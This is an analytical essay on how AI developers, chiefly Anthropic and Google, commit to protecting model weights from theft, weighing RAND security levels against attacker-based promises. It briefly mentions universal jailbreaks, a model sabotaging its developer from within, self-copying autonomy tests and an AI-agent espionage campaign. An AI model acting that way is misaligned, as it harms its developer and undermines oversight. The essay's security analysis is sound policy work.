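- **Approved software only.** Company devices run only programs on an approved list, which helps block less sophisticated malware.
- **Review of code changes.** "Some changes" to sensitive code need additional reviews, and Claude helps to check routine ones. RAND's SL3 list is stricter and covers every change.

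Anthropic also reported that it used honeypots, that 5.2 per cent of its employees worked on security or related tasks, and that outside auditors had suggested important improvements to its original design. It was still working to reduce "exceptions and bypasses" to its controls. It mentioned several certifications and American standards, but not RAND, in the part of the report about existing guidance.

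The report covers only some of the more than 100 new controls, so readers can't tell whether Anthropic lacks a measure that RAND lists, such as two independent security layers, or chose not to mention it.

This is the closest Anthropic seems to have come to the list it promised in 2023. Neither its policy updates nor versions 2.2 and 3.4 of the policy contain anything presented as that list. For ASL-2, version 2.2 reprints the six original themes almost unchanged, but drops a promise to watch for customers who extract a model's abilities through mass queries. The 2025 report refers readers to Anthropic's online trust centre for its ASL-2 controls, so a fuller account may exist there. For ASL-3, Anthropic has published a plan and a selection of measures, but not a comprehensive list of what it implemented.

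### The footnote about insiders

Version 2.2 took effect on 14 May 2025, and Anthropic activated ASL-3 later that month. The main text still counts "internal employees" among the attackers in scope, but a footnote divides them into two groups. "Basic" insiders have no permanent or temporary access to systems that process the weights, while "sophisticated" insiders have such access or can request it. Anthropic promises robust controls against basic insiders and puts sophisticated ones out of scope, along with any insider working for a state. Before version 2.2, Anthropic explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders".

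"Sophisticated" is misleading here because the definition depends on access, not on skill. A researcher who works with the weights every day counts as sophisticated even if they know nothing about hacking. The standard therefore doesn't cover the employees best placed to steal the weights. RAND's OC3 tier includes these insiders, so meeting ASL-3 no longer implies meeting RAND's goal for SL3.

| Attacker | Version 1.0 (2023) | Version 2.0 (2024) | Version 2.2 (2025) |
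|---|---|---|---|
| Criminals, terrorists, corporate spies | Unlikely to succeed | In scope | In scope |
| Employees without access to systems that process weights | Not named as attackers, but subject to the insider programme | In scope | In scope |
| Employees with such access | Not named as attackers, but subject to the insider programme | In scope, unless highly sophisticated and working for a state | Out of scope |
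| States that target Anthropic | Could succeed only at significant expense | Out of scope | Out of scope |

Anthropic narrowed its commitment in version 2.2, an update it described as a "minor revision" to a footnote, but left the families of controls as they were. The company's actual security may not have changed either. Two-party control, for example, still makes it harder for a researcher to take the weights. The update changed the test for whether the controls were good enough. Under the old wording, Anthropic would have had to argue that it was highly protected against most of its own researchers before declaring the standard met. The new wording removed that requirement. The timing doesn't prove that Anthropic would have failed the old test, but it meant that the company never had to claim publicly that it had passed.

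A reader could easily miss the change because the policy's summary still describes the standard as high protection "against non-state attackers", a category that includes a disgruntled researcher.

Anthropic gave its reasons in the change log. ASL-3 applies partly to models that could help people with basic technical training make CBRN weapons. Anthropic's concern is that large numbers of people could use such a model without safeguards. It thinks this is more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak, a way of prompting that reliably defeats the safeguards, than through theft. Relatively few employees could steal the weights, so Anthropic thinks they do not affect the risk much. The standard also applies to models that could automate the work of a junior AI researcher. With these models, Anthropic worries mainly that the model could sabotage the company from within, which generally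 does not require theft.

The reasoning about AI research is sound but limited. The reasoning about weapons, like Google's, overlooks that a single thief could publish the weights. Anthropic may well be right that a jailbreak is the more likely route, but theft would be more serious, because Anthropic plans to fix newly discovered jailbreaks within days or weeks and could never recall stolen weights. Nevo's example of a chief executive and 50 trusted staff also suggests that a small number of employees is less reassuring than it sounds.

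### What Anthropic now commits to

Anthropic replaced the policy in February 2026 with version 3.0. Version 3.4, from July, was still the newest listed when Anthropic (2026) updated its policy page on 2 December. The company now separates its own plans from "ambitious industry-wide recommendations", which it says it cannot commit to following alone. It argues that if one careful developer pauses while others move ahead, the least careful developers set the pace and the world may end up less safe.

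Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists these side by side for four capability thresholds. Three of them directly concern theft of the weights.

| What the model can do | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation to the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic technical training make known types of chemical or biological weapon | Maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections | A strong argument that theft will not make small teams much more dangerous; precautions against opportunistic theft |
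| Stand in for the rare experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | Apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses | The same argument for well-resourced attackers; security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" |
| Automate or dramatically accelerate top-level research, including AI research | Complete ambitious security research projects; log and analyse all critical AI development | The same argument for teams backed by leading states; roughly SL4; protection against insiders up to the chief executive |

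Before the rewrite, Anthropic itself committed to protecting against states. Version 2.2 required "at minimum" an ASL-4 security standard, which would stop state-level thieves, for a model that dramatically accelerated AI progress. The nearest equivalent is now in the right-hand column. Commentators disagree about whether the rewrite improved the policy, though the blogger thezvi welcomed the mention of SL4 in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

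Anthropic's firmest remaining promise about security is to keep its measures at least as robust as they are now. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a separate page of goals, Anthropic (2026) writes that it "can and will maintain the rigor of our protections" but cannot assure a particular level of effectiveness against future attackers. It now hopes and expects to be highly protected against most attackers. After naming its attackers in 2024, the company has partly gone back to promising measures, but this promise is unusual because it doesn't list the measures, most of which are unpublished.

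Anthropic does promise to describe its safeguards in a Risk Report published every three to six months. It must then keep its practice in line with that description or report noteworthy changes. If the report described a control such as two-party approval, Anthropic would break the policy if it dropped the control without reporting the change. How much this achieves depends on how specific the descriptions are.

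Some of the recommendations can also become binding on Anthropic. Suppose it has, or will soon have, a model that crosses the threshold for automated AI research, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. Anthropic must then make the strong argument that it recommends to the industry, and delay development until it can. If all the competitors with such models have strong safeguards, Anthropic must match those safeguards. Neither requirement applies in a close race where a competitor with such a model lacks strong safeguards.

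### What "RAND SL4" means

Anthropic does not specify whether "RAND SL4" refers to the attackers, the measures or both, but the surrounding text suggests the attackers. There, Anthropic writes that security should depend on the strongest plausible attackers outside a credible safety regime for the industry, and that actors inside the regime need not treat one another as threats. In an appendix, Anthropic calls specific lists of controls "overly rigid" for future models and says it prefers to focus on the argument a developer should make and the actors that argument should address.

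On this reading, SL4 is shorthand for being able to stop most OC4 operations. But Anthropic's policy does not set RAND's measures aside, as Google's does in a footnote, so a developer trying to work out what "roughly in line" with SL4 requires would reasonably start with RAND's SL4 list.

If SL4 refers to the attackers, it is too low for one of Anthropic's goals. For automated AI research, a developer is supposed to argue that theft won't make even teams backed by leading states significantly more dangerous. SL4 covers only the standard operations of such states, not their top-priority ones. Stealing a model that could greatly speed up AI research seems like an obvious top priority.

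### Security goals and the threshold for AI research

Anthropic calls the Roadmap's aims public goals and "not hard commitments". The main security goal is to achieve "a strong majority" of a list of company-wide improvements by July 2027. In October 2026 Anthropic added goals for the physical security of data centres, which matters more now that it is building its own. Anthropic evidently finds lists of measures useful for planning its work, though it considers them too rigid for defining future safeguards.

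*Previous goals* (2026), Anthropic's archive of earlier Roadmap entries, lists the more ambitious research projects. One candidate in February 2026 was a pilot in which all work with the models, including research and training, would go through an interface instead of using the raw weights directly. The proposal resembles the managed interfaces of version 1.0 and suggests that some internal work still used the raw weights directly more than two years after that version.

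Anthropic chose two other projects. For the first, it built prototypes of its main systems under extreme security to see how much isolated networks would slow its staff. In May it had doubted that such networks were feasible within one or two years, but by October it planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. It had mostly postponed the matching physical security. The second project checks that a model's answers come from a particular set of weights, which helps more against tampering than against theft.

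These projects have mattered more since November 2026, when Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold for AI-assisted research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reported that the company based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models, and did not consider its newest released model to have met the threshold. At this threshold, Anthropic recommends security roughly in line with SL4 for the industry, but its own plan requires only the projects, the logging and some measures unrelated to theft.

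On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up, according to Eadicicco (2026), *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The policy allows the company to pause even when none of its conditions requires one. Pausing releases limits what customers can do with a new model, but an unreleased model's weights still need protection from theft.

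## The case for naming the attacker and leaving the controls open

Google and Anthropic both began by publishing measures and later moved towards attacker-based commitments, which are promises to stop a named kind of attacker with whatever controls the developer chooses. Under a measure-based commitment, a developer promises to put named controls in place. People who favour attacker-based commitments argue mainly that a developer writing a policy today doesn't know which controls will matter most when it has a more dangerous model to protect.

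### Lists go out of date

In its current framework, Google DeepMind says it expects the concrete measures behind each level "to evolve substantially" because AI security is an area of active research, so it may choose them only when a model reaches the capability in question, in light of the threats at that time. RAND also expected its lists of measures to need corrections. It warned that its AI-specific measures, such as software that detects and blocks hostile prompts, were less reliable than most of the others and would change rapidly.

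Some judgements from 2024 about what is practical are already out of date. Some of RAND's experts thought that limits on outgoing data would severely harm legitimate work, but a year later Anthropic had a preliminary version of these limits in place while it continued to release leading models. Anthropic's doubts about whether isolated networks were feasible eased within five months in 2026.

A list can allow for such changes. RAND's SL4 list includes confidential computing "when available", because the versions for AI chips in 2024 did not protect against someone with physical access to the hardware. RAND also sets conditions for a suitable product, such as keeping the key that decrypts the weights inside the protected hardware and running only audited code there. A developer bound by that entry would have to adopt the technique once a suitable product existed, even if RAND never issued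 a new edition. The SL3 list similarly includes the measures of a US Defense Department certification that the department was still writing.

Changes in what attackers can do are harder to write into a list. RAND sorts attackers largely by people, time and money, and AI now lets the same people do more. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (2026), a study for the UK AI Security Institute, tested whether access to AI helped people below expert level carry out attacks. Participants generally struggled even with AI, and the improvement was not statistically significant. Four weeks later, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reported that the AI of April 2026 makes offensive cyber abilities much more widely available than 2025 models did, even to people without special expertise. The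 later study examined AI agents, which carry out tasks themselves, so part of the difference between the two studies' results may come from the set-up rather than from better models.

Anthropic gave its maximum risk score to a cyber espionage campaign it disrupted in November 2025, although the attackers used about as many techniques as medium-risk actors do. They stood out because they had an AI agent link the stages of the attack.

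The best argument for naming the attacker is probably that attackers may become more capable. Suppose AI agents gave a lone professional, who belongs to OC2, a criminal group's ability to find and use a zero-day. On RAND's scale, the professional's chance of success would rise from 20–40 per cent to 60–80 per cent. The SL2 list, which has none of the independent security layers that RAND adds at SL3, might then be too weak for the attacker it is meant to stop. If so, a developer that had promised to stop OC2 attackers would have to add defences, but one that had promised only the SL2 list would not.

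An attacker-based commitment can become false without any change inside the company. Outsiders would see no difference, so the approach depends on the developer noticing. The commitment also needs a date, because the same budget buys an OC2 attacker more capability as AI improves, while RAND's feasibility scores describe 2024. Google's remark about current threats suggests that its commitment covers stronger attacks as attackers improve, though its framework never says so.

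Developers and researchers can also revise an outdated list of security measures. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) sets out requirements for RAND's highest level, SL5, as an overlay that states only what the level adds to existing high-security baselines, and it leaves a detailed mapping to those baselines for future revisions. RAND's own lists would be slower to update, because someone would have to collect new scores from experts and settle the disagreements again. But a developer that relies on an attacker-based commitment has to do much of the same work in private.

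### The same control can protect one developer more than another

Some developers own their data centres, and others rent computing from cloud providers. RAND's requirements for rented computing differ considerably from level to level.

| Level | What RAND says about cloud providers |
|---|---|
| SL1 | The weights sit mainly in the data centres of standard cloud providers |
| SL2 | Using a standard provider is enough to meet the requirement for guarded data centres |
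| SL3 | The cloud network is dedicated to sensitive data, and the machines are not shared with other organisations |
| SL4 | Standard cloud service is probably inadequate; the developer's hardware needs at least a separate room |

A developer that kept its weights in its own, better guarded building would fail the SL1 entry if it were read literally. At SL3, RAND suggests hourly sweeps of the premises for intruders. With its own data centre, a developer would be protecting the machines that hold the weights, but one that rents from a cloud provider might be protecting only its offices and would depend on the provider for the rest.

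RAND's SL3 minimum for security staff is also a sensible check on a small specialist firm but of little use for judging a conglomerate. A laboratory with 400 employees needs two dozen security staff. A company with 100,000 employees needs 5 per cent of them, or 5,000, even if most of its staff work on products unrelated to AI.

These examples show that a list needs conditions and alternatives, and RAND's lists already contain some. The SL3 entry on cloud networks is qualified with "if applicable", and a developer can choose among three ways of restricting access to the weights or devise another. Many other measures barely depend on who owns the building. A company can require two people to approve a change to sensitive code, screen its staff or cap the number of people with access wherever its servers are. In the SL4 row of the table, the difference in infrastructure is also a difference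 in security, so a developer that rents standard cloud service would learn from the list that it probably can't reach SL4 without changing its arrangements.

### Promising particular controls can waste effort

Zach Stein-Perlman, who compares AI companies' safety commitments, made one of the clearest statements of this argument, though he began with the opposite view. When Anthropic rewrote its policy in October 2024, he complained in *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* (2024) that the new security standard was "more vague and meta". Anthropic had dropped various specifics from the 2023 version, and he thought the new text fell far short of what would be needed if other companies adopted it.

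A commenter named Ryan agreed that the specifics were gone, but replied that the standard was now much more precise about what Anthropic had to defend against and how it would model threats and validate its defences. For example, the 2023 policy used the term "non-state attackers", whereas the new one listed which groups were in and out of scope. He considered these the most important aspects of a security standard, though he thought the guidance on auditing was still too imprecise.

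Stein-Perlman then added a note saying he had changed his mind. He still wished that strong promises about particular safeguards were the best approach, but "we don't know which mitigations will be best to focus on". He thought tying a company to specific ones would waste resources, and that a more general commitment was better. He added a condition: "Strong versions require external auditing." His reversal therefore supports attacker-based commitments that an outsider checks, which is more than Anthropic's policy or Google's framework currently provides.

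Ryan was right that a list of attackers can be more precise than a list of loosely worded measures, but the rest of the commitment must be precise too. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of several companies' policies, praises Google for giving reasons for its recommended levels but calls the phrase "generally aligned with RAND SL 2" a vague qualifier. Developers can also change a precise list of attackers. After Anthropic moved employees with access to the weights out of scope in May 2025, Greenblatt (2025), in *Ryan Greenblatt's Quick takes*, accused it of "quietly lowering the bar at the last minute so you can meet requirements". Greenblatt could identify the change because Anthropic had named its attackers, but naming them did not make the company keep its promise.

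Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's policy, draws on his experience inside the company in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), where he calls rigid commitments a "double-edged sword". A commitment makes it harder for a company to do the wrong thing later if the company correctly predicted what would be needed, but harder to do the right thing if it predicted badly. He adds that staff who have to carry out a measure they find unreasonable may follow its wording but miss its purpose, and may come to resent safety work in general.

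Karnofsky's main example from security is Anthropic's preparation for ASL-3. The company concentrated on a handful of measures, especially limits on outgoing data. He thinks the limits were a fairly good bet but worries that Anthropic neglected the "unsexy" side of security, the many small improvements that help against a wide range of threats.

The example does not fit the argument very well. Anthropic was working under the attacker-based standard of 2024, which did not specifically require limits on outgoing data, so a promise to install that control can't have caused the imbalance. Karnofsky also says people disagreed about which attackers Anthropic was trying to stop. Some thought they included even technically sophisticated employees with authorised access to the weights, while others assumed a less demanding goal, which he believes Anthropic probably met without the limits. If he is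 right, some of the wasted effort came from an unclear goal.

Karnofsky objects to binding promises that a company makes far in advance or has little chance of keeping. He expects Anthropic's newer Roadmap to motivate staff partly because its goals are more specific and realistic. A developer could therefore avoid his objection by promising named controls for, say, the next year and publicly replacing them when it finds something better. RAND's experts disagreed about which measures matter most, so a developer could expect to make such replacements fairly often.

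### Publishing controls may help attackers

RAND supports a limited version of this argument. It accepts that companies have information about their security that they "cannot effectively or responsibly communicate externally", and its lists include secrecy as a measure. At SL3, most employees should not know which honeypots are in use. At SL4, the developer treats at least significant parts of its system for protecting the weights as sensitive, forbids staff to discuss that system outside secure locations, and runs monitoring tools that most employees cannot see. A developer that published every detail of its controls would depart from RAND's list.

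But developers already publish a good deal about their security controls, including Google's examples for Security Level 2+ and Anthropic's account of its ASL-3 controls. A thief who reads Anthropic's account learns that one stolen password won't be enough to take the model's weights, but not whose approval to forge or how slowly to copy the weights to avoid detection.

Both companies evidently consider it safe to name a control as long as they keep its settings private. Most entries on RAND's lists give about that much detail, apart from the example numbers. Secrecy is therefore a good reason to omit settings and locations from a public commitment, but a weak reason to omit the controls themselves. Some controls also work better when people know about them. RAND wants employees at AI companies to know that their employer monitors their interactions with the weights, because this deters theft.

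Publication can also improve security inside the company. Karnofsky worked on Anthropic's public report about its ASL-3 protections and found that gathering everything in one place made the biggest weaknesses clearer. Since then, when colleagues have considered loosening a safeguard against misuse, somebody has often pointed out that Anthropic would have to explain the change in its next update.

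Disclosing gaps is a more serious problem. A developer that promised the whole SL3 list and then announced that it had not finished the second independent layer would give attackers a useful hint. In 2025, Anthropic admitted to gaps in its own controls without saying where they were. A developer can report the details confidentially to an auditor or a government. The public would then know which controls the company had promised, but not always which were incomplete.

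### General standards have moved away from fixed levels

RAND cites the Cybersecurity Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a guide that organisations of all kinds use to manage security risks, as its example of the trend away from fixed levels. By that measure, Google and Anthropic are following ordinary security practice, and RAND's fixed lists are the exception.

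RAND departed from the trend deliberately, chiefly because the public would share the consequences of an AI company's mistakes. It also observed that the trend applies to general frameworks. Standards for a narrower type of system, goal or industry may favour concrete requirements, because the systems they cover have more in common. RAND's examples are standards for industrial control systems, encryption modules and the software supply chain. It considered its own lists closer to these prescriptive standards.

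Some general guidance also still uses levels. The US cybersecurity agency CISA publishes a maturity model for "zero trust", an approach in which a system checks every access request, even those from inside the network. The model has four stages, and RAND assigns one of them to each level from SL1 to SL4.

The protection of model weights belongs with the narrow standards if developers are enough alike. They differ in size and in where they run their models, as noted in the argument about infrastructure. But they all guard the same kind of very large file, and a thief could try the same 38 routes to it at any of them. They have much more in common than NIST can assume of the users of a general framework.

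## The case for tying each level to concrete measures

Supporters of measure-based commitments object that a level defined only by its attacker lets the company making the promise decide what would stop that attacker and whether its own security meets that standard. An honest and competent developer could get both decisions wrong, and one under commercial pressure has a reason to err in its own favour. Supporters can make this objection without believing that RAND's lists are perfect.

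### A label that means the same thing everywhere

RAND describes OC3 attackers fairly precisely, including their numbers and budget. But a security team that promises to stop them still has to judge what such people could do to its own systems, and experts disagree about that. RAND's interviewees gave fairly similar answers about ordinary digital attacks, such as exploiting software flaws or stealing passwords, but differed much more on physical break-ins, compromised suppliers and recruiting employees. RAND adds that even some senior security experts don't know certain offensive tools exist or assume they are infeasible, and that many underestimate how easy others are to get. For example, a USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a device costs $180.

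Suppose two of RAND's interviewees each ran security at an AI company. One, who thinks the SL3 list would stop every attacker, including states, could implement that list and claim SL5 in good faith. The other, who thinks no system can seriously hinder a state's top-priority operation, could implement the much stricter SL4 list and would claim SL4 at most. The company with the weaker defences would have the higher label. RAND heard both opinions in its interviews, though it doesn't report how many people held them.

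RAND warned that organisations can reach "wildly different conceptions" of what stops an attacker. It wrote lists of security measures for each level to give everyone a common reference point, and a label that names only the attacker leaves out that reference point.

Karnofsky's account of confusion among Anthropic's staff over the ASL-3 security goal adds little to this argument. The staff disagreed about which attackers to stop, so a clearer description of the attackers would have resolved this without a list of measures.

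If RAND's experts misjudged what stops OC3 attackers, every company that followed their list of security measures would make the same mistake. But other experts could find the error in a public list and correct it for everyone, which they can't do when a company keeps its judgement private.

A developer could restore most of the levels' shared meaning by stating which measures on RAND's list it had left out or replaced, and why, so the argument does not show that developers should commit to every measure.

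### One open route is enough

RAND warns that different kinds of attack can often be independent paths to the weights, so extra defence on one path does not make up for a gap on another.

Suppose a developer has a model that needs SL3. Its security team knows software best and does more in that area than RAND asks. It installs critical updates within a day, has two people check every change to sensitive code, and pays an elite outside team to attack its network. The attack fails. The developer's security staff think of OC3 as criminal hackers, so they conclude that they have just stopped attackers of that kind and report that the company has reached SL3.

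Months earlier, though, a researcher copied a saved version of the model to a test server and forgot about it. RAND lists such copies as an attack vector, and other organisations have lost data this way. Attackers exploited backups of Uber's user data in a less secure environment, and a laptop stolen from a US Department of Veterans Affairs employee held personal data on 17.5 million veterans and serving personnel.

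The company also has no defence against bribery. Its managers trust their staff, but loyalty protects the company less than they assume. RAND points out that an attacker can pretend to be anyone and can hide any improper aim. An employee who thinks AI companies are too secretive might help an attacker posing as a campaigner for openness. Another, who would never knowingly sell secrets, might accept money to try out a new product.

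Suppose an OC3 attacker has a 5 per cent chance of getting the weights through the company's software, 30 per cent through the forgotten copy and 60 per cent through a bribed employee. If the routes are independent and the attacker tries all three, the chance that all three fail is 0.95 × 0.70 × 0.40, or about 27 per cent. The attacker therefore has about a 73 per cent chance of getting the weights.

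| What the developer does | Software | Forgotten copy | Bribery | Chance that at least one works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 5% | 30% | 60% | 73.4% |
| Makes software attacks half as likely to work | 2.5% | 30% | 60% | 72.7% |
| Sets up an insider threat programme instead | 5% | 30% | 10% | 40.2% |
| Sets up the programme and deletes the copy | 5% | 0% | 10% | 14.5% |

The average of the three original chances is only 32 per cent, which makes the system seem likely to withstand an attack. More work on software, the team's speciality, barely changes the outcome. The percentages are invented. RAND's score for bribery by OC3 attackers does correspond to 60 to 80 per cent, but it describes a weakly defended company and counts bribes that only bring the attacker a step closer to the weights.

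Checking against the SL3 list would have exposed both gaps. The list calls for keeping the weights in a few centrally managed locations and running an insider threat programme, and patching cannot achieve either.

But the developer didn't necessarily need RAND's measures. If its staff had gone through RAND's 38 attack vectors and asked how they would handle each one, they would have found the same gaps and could have closed them in their own way. Anthropic's ASL-3 standard requires a similar exercise, in which the company models the threats and expects to have independent experts validate the result. Even so, since May 2025 that standard has excluded from its scope the employees most worth bribing, those with access to systems that process the weights.

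The example is therefore a strong argument against a bare promise to stop OC3 attackers, but a weaker one against a promise that covers every attack route and leaves the choice of controls open.

### When a developer sets its own test

Better security costs money and slows research, and the need for it becomes urgent when a company has a new model ready to release. A developer that has committed to stopping a certain class of attacker can then build the missing controls or conclude that it doesn't need them. If it also designs the test of whether its controls are adequate, outsiders can't easily tell which it did, because the level has the same name either way.

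A commenter on *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, a forum post about the 2024 rewrite, made this complaint about the whole policy. The commenter thought that "practically nothing is predefined", including the safeguards, and that the chief executive who reviews the evidence is "hugely incentivized" to release models. In *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, Stein-Perlman accepted that exact safeguards are hard to work out in advance, but thought this made the checks on each decision far more important. As he read them, Anthropic's checks amounted to little more than a decision by the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer.

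He also applied what he called the LeCun test, named after an AI researcher who is sceptical of catastrophic risk. A policy passes if it would still be good enough when adopted by a company that cared less about the danger. A promise that depends on the developer's good judgement fails almost by definition.

The argument predicts that developers will let the substance of a level slip while its name stays the same. The evidence so far supports parts of that prediction:

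- **Pressure.** Karnofsky reports in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" at Anthropic to declare that its models lacked dangerous capabilities and that its safeguards were on track. He doesn't think the company made any unreasonable decisions as a result. His account is good evidence of the pressure, since it does not flatter his employer, but weaker evidence that nobody gave in to it.
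- **An easier standard under the same name.** Anthropic took employees with access out of the scope of ASL-3 eight days before it announced that the protections were in place, the change that Greenblatt criticised. This is the closest match to the prediction. But Anthropic narrowed its published list of attackers, whereas the argument concerns controls that a company could weaken without telling anyone.

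In other cases, developers have chosen stricter levels. Google raised its recommendation for several capabilities from level 2 to 2+, and changed the label accordingly. Anthropic applied ASL-3 to Claude Opus 4 because, according to Karnofsky, it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. Anthropic made that judgement itself, and a company determined to avoid the stricter requirements could have been more lenient.

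None of these cases shows a developer approving controls it believed were inadequate. Companies keep most of their controls private, so such a case would be hard to detect, and the lack of a known example is only mildly reassuring.

Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, looked for lessons in seven US regimes that enforce security standards in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. Oversight bodies set up these regimes because they believed market forces alone would not produce adequate safeguards. The researchers expect that self-regulation would leave security uneven across AI companies. This is a reasonable forecast from other industries, but the researchers didn't measure AI companies' actual security.

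A list of measures would not remove the temptation. Anthropic had one in 2023 and replaced it a year later. Karnofsky attributes much of the pressure to the old policy's requirement that Anthropic pause or slow down if it fell short. If failing to complete RAND's SL4 list also triggered a pause, staff would feel similar pressure to declare it complete.

Still, if each level were tied to concrete measures, developers would have less room to persuade themselves that they had met it. It is fairly simple to check whether two people must approve every change to sensitive code. Judging whether a criminal group would probably fail to steal the weights requires a forecast, and a hopeful person can be too optimistic without lying.

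### SaferAI's criticism of Anthropic's rewrite

Concrete measures also give outsiders something to hold a company to. In comments that a reader quoted under *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a critic at SaferAI, an AI safety organisation, argued that Anthropic gave this up in October 2024 by replacing precisely defined capability thresholds and safeguards with qualitative descriptions. Instead of detailing measures, the critic wrote, the company now stated objectives and said it would prove that it had met them when required. The critic called this a "trust us to handle it appropriately" approach, and had expected the policy to become more specific as Anthropic gained experience.

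A commenter in the same discussion agreed that the new policy was vaguer but denied that the old one had been precise. SaferAI's main example was the 2023 capability threshold, under which a model reached ASL-3 if it succeeded at 50 per cent of a set of tasks that tested whether it could copy itself and survive on its own. The commenter pointed out that another part of the policy described those tasks as only illustrative. The commenter also thought the ASL-3 security standard had not become weaker, but called both versions "quite vague".

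The history of the 50 per cent figure supports the reply, because even someone who compares such policies closely misunderstood what this apparently exact number committed Anthropic to. Stein-Perlman had accused Anthropic of misreporting the threshold as a mere warning line when it tested an earlier model. Anthropic employees disagreed, and another commenter went back to the original wording, which described the five listed tasks as examples and placeholders. Stein-Perlman then withdrew the accusation.

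The security themes in version 1.0 had the same weakness in places. Anthropic promised that its cloud networks would "follow secure design patterns", which almost any company would say its networks do. It also promised to limit how many queries each set of credentials could make, but didn't give the limit. By contrast, an auditor could have checked whether Anthropic enforced its ban on direct downloads of the weights, but the 2024 version dropped that ban.

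SaferAI therefore overstated how precise the first version was, but it was right about the direction of the change. It also had reason to expect more detail, since Anthropic had promised a fuller list of measures once RAND's report was out.

Anthropic's 2025 report on its ASL-3 protections partly addresses the complaint, because it explains some of the controls the company chose. Readers can judge those controls and compare them with the plan Anthropic published in October 2024. But the plan was non-binding, so Anthropic would not have broken a promise if it left out a control it had planned.

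### A finished checklist can leave a system insecure

The main objection to lists of measures is that a developer can complete every item and still have its weights stolen. RAND concedes much of this. It recommends "mature and effective versions" of each control, which implies that a company can have immature and ineffective ones. Its list of attack vectors includes security policies that exist on paper but are not properly put into practice. In a set of more than 20,000 publicly reported US data breaches, over 11 per cent involved an organisation disclosing information by mistake. RAND also infers from a US intelligence assessment that the security requirements for American critical infrastructure do not consistently keep out foreign states.

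The objection that a developer can complete the list and remain insecure applies at least as much to attacker-based commitments. A developer can also remain insecure after modelling its threats and choosing its own controls. RAND's warning about organisations that follow instructions but stay insecure is about frameworks that are too flexible. A missing item on the list can still be a useful warning if the developer has put nothing equivalent in its place.

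Some of RAND's measures also test whether the others work. The SL4 list includes isolated storage, along with a test in which the developer plants software inside the protected environment that tries to copy itself and contact the internet. Many classified government networks undergo similar tests. One expert told RAND that about 300 unintended communications a year occurred on such networks, which are supposed to have no outside connection. A developer that carried out the whole list would have a good chance of finding these leaks, which it would miss if it only isolated its storage.

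RAND also concedes that a prescriptive list can distract an organisation from its particular needs, and this objection is harder to answer. A team that has to spend time on honeypots it considers useless has less time to fix a weakness it already knows about. The distraction is probably minor at SL2, where the experts largely agreed on the measures, and much greater at SL4 and SL5, where the measures are expensive and the experts disagreed about what was necessary. The case for binding developers to RAND's lists is therefore stronger at the lower levels.

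A list also achieves little if nobody checks that developers follow it. Mitch and colleagues found that regimes have security gaps more often when they are weak on any of four elements: capable leadership, clear requirements, verification and enforcement. RAND's lists could supply the requirements but not the other three.

A developer can also promise both the measures and the result, as Anthropic did in 2023. If a test then showed that an attacker could still steal the weights, the developer would not have kept its promise, even if it had completed every measure on the list.

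## Proposals that fix the goal and demand equivalent measures

As a middle course between promising every measure on a list and promising only a result, a developer could follow the list by default and, wherever it departs from it, show that its substitute stops the same attack. RAND already allows for this in one entry of its SL3 list, which calls for the measures in NIST SP 800-171, a set of US government requirements for contractors that handle sensitive but unclassified information, "or equivalent". That phrase alone leaves open what counts as equivalent and who decides. Engineers who secure factories and power plants have had rules for such substitutions for more than a decade.

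### Substitutes in industrial security

One of the more concrete frameworks that RAND cites is ISA/IEC 62443, a family of standards for the computers that control industrial equipment. The International Society of Automation (ISA) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish it. Like RAND's levels, its four security levels each correspond to a type of attacker. Schneider Electric's *IEC 62443 Standard*, a manufacturer's guide, grades the attackers by their skills, motivation, means and resources. Both scales abbreviate their levels as SL, but meeting SL3 in ISA/IEC 62443 doesn't imply meeting RAND's SL3.

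Each level also has what ISA's *Security for industrial automation and control systems, Part 3-3* (2013) calls a "common, minimum set of requirements" for reaching it. These specify what a control system must be able to do, such as identify its users or restrict the flow of data, but engineers can decide how it does so.

A system can reach a level even if some of its parts don't. If a pump controller is too old to check who is sending it commands, the plant's owner can put a newer device in front of it that does the checking. ISA calls this a compensating countermeasure and lets it count towards the level, as long as the designers document it thoroughly so that testers and auditors can take it into account. Some requirements also allow exceptions, for example where meeting them would stop the control system from doing its basic job, but the owner may then need a compensating countermeasure.

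A substitute has to do what the missing measure would have done. For example, a higher fence around an industrial plant would not make up for a controller that accepts commands from anyone on the network. RAND's warning about separate routes to the weights implies the same rule.

### Three readings of "aligned with SL3"

The industrial standards also separate three things that a developer might mean by a security level. According to *The ISA/IEC 62443 Approach to Security*, a guide from the chip maker Microchip, an owner first assesses the risks and sets a target level, then buys components, each with a capability level. After installation, the owner checks whether the achieved level is at least as high as the target.

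If a developer says that its security is "aligned with SL3", it could mean any of the three.

| Kind of level | What the developer would be claiming | What would support the claim | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | The model needs protection from OC3 attackers | A risk assessment | The developer may not have built the defences |
| Capability | The developer's systems could stop OC3 attackers if staff set them up and used them properly | Designs and product specifications | Staff may have switched controls off or granted exceptions |
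| Achieved | The defences, as they run today, can likely stop OC3 attackers | Configuration records, audits and attack tests | The evidence may be old or cover only some systems |

Suppose a developer buys a storage system that can require two approvals before anyone copies the weights. If the setting is off, or 30 engineers are exempt from it, the developer has less protection than the system can provide. Such gaps occur in practice, as Anthropic was still working to reduce "exceptions and bypasses" in 2025.

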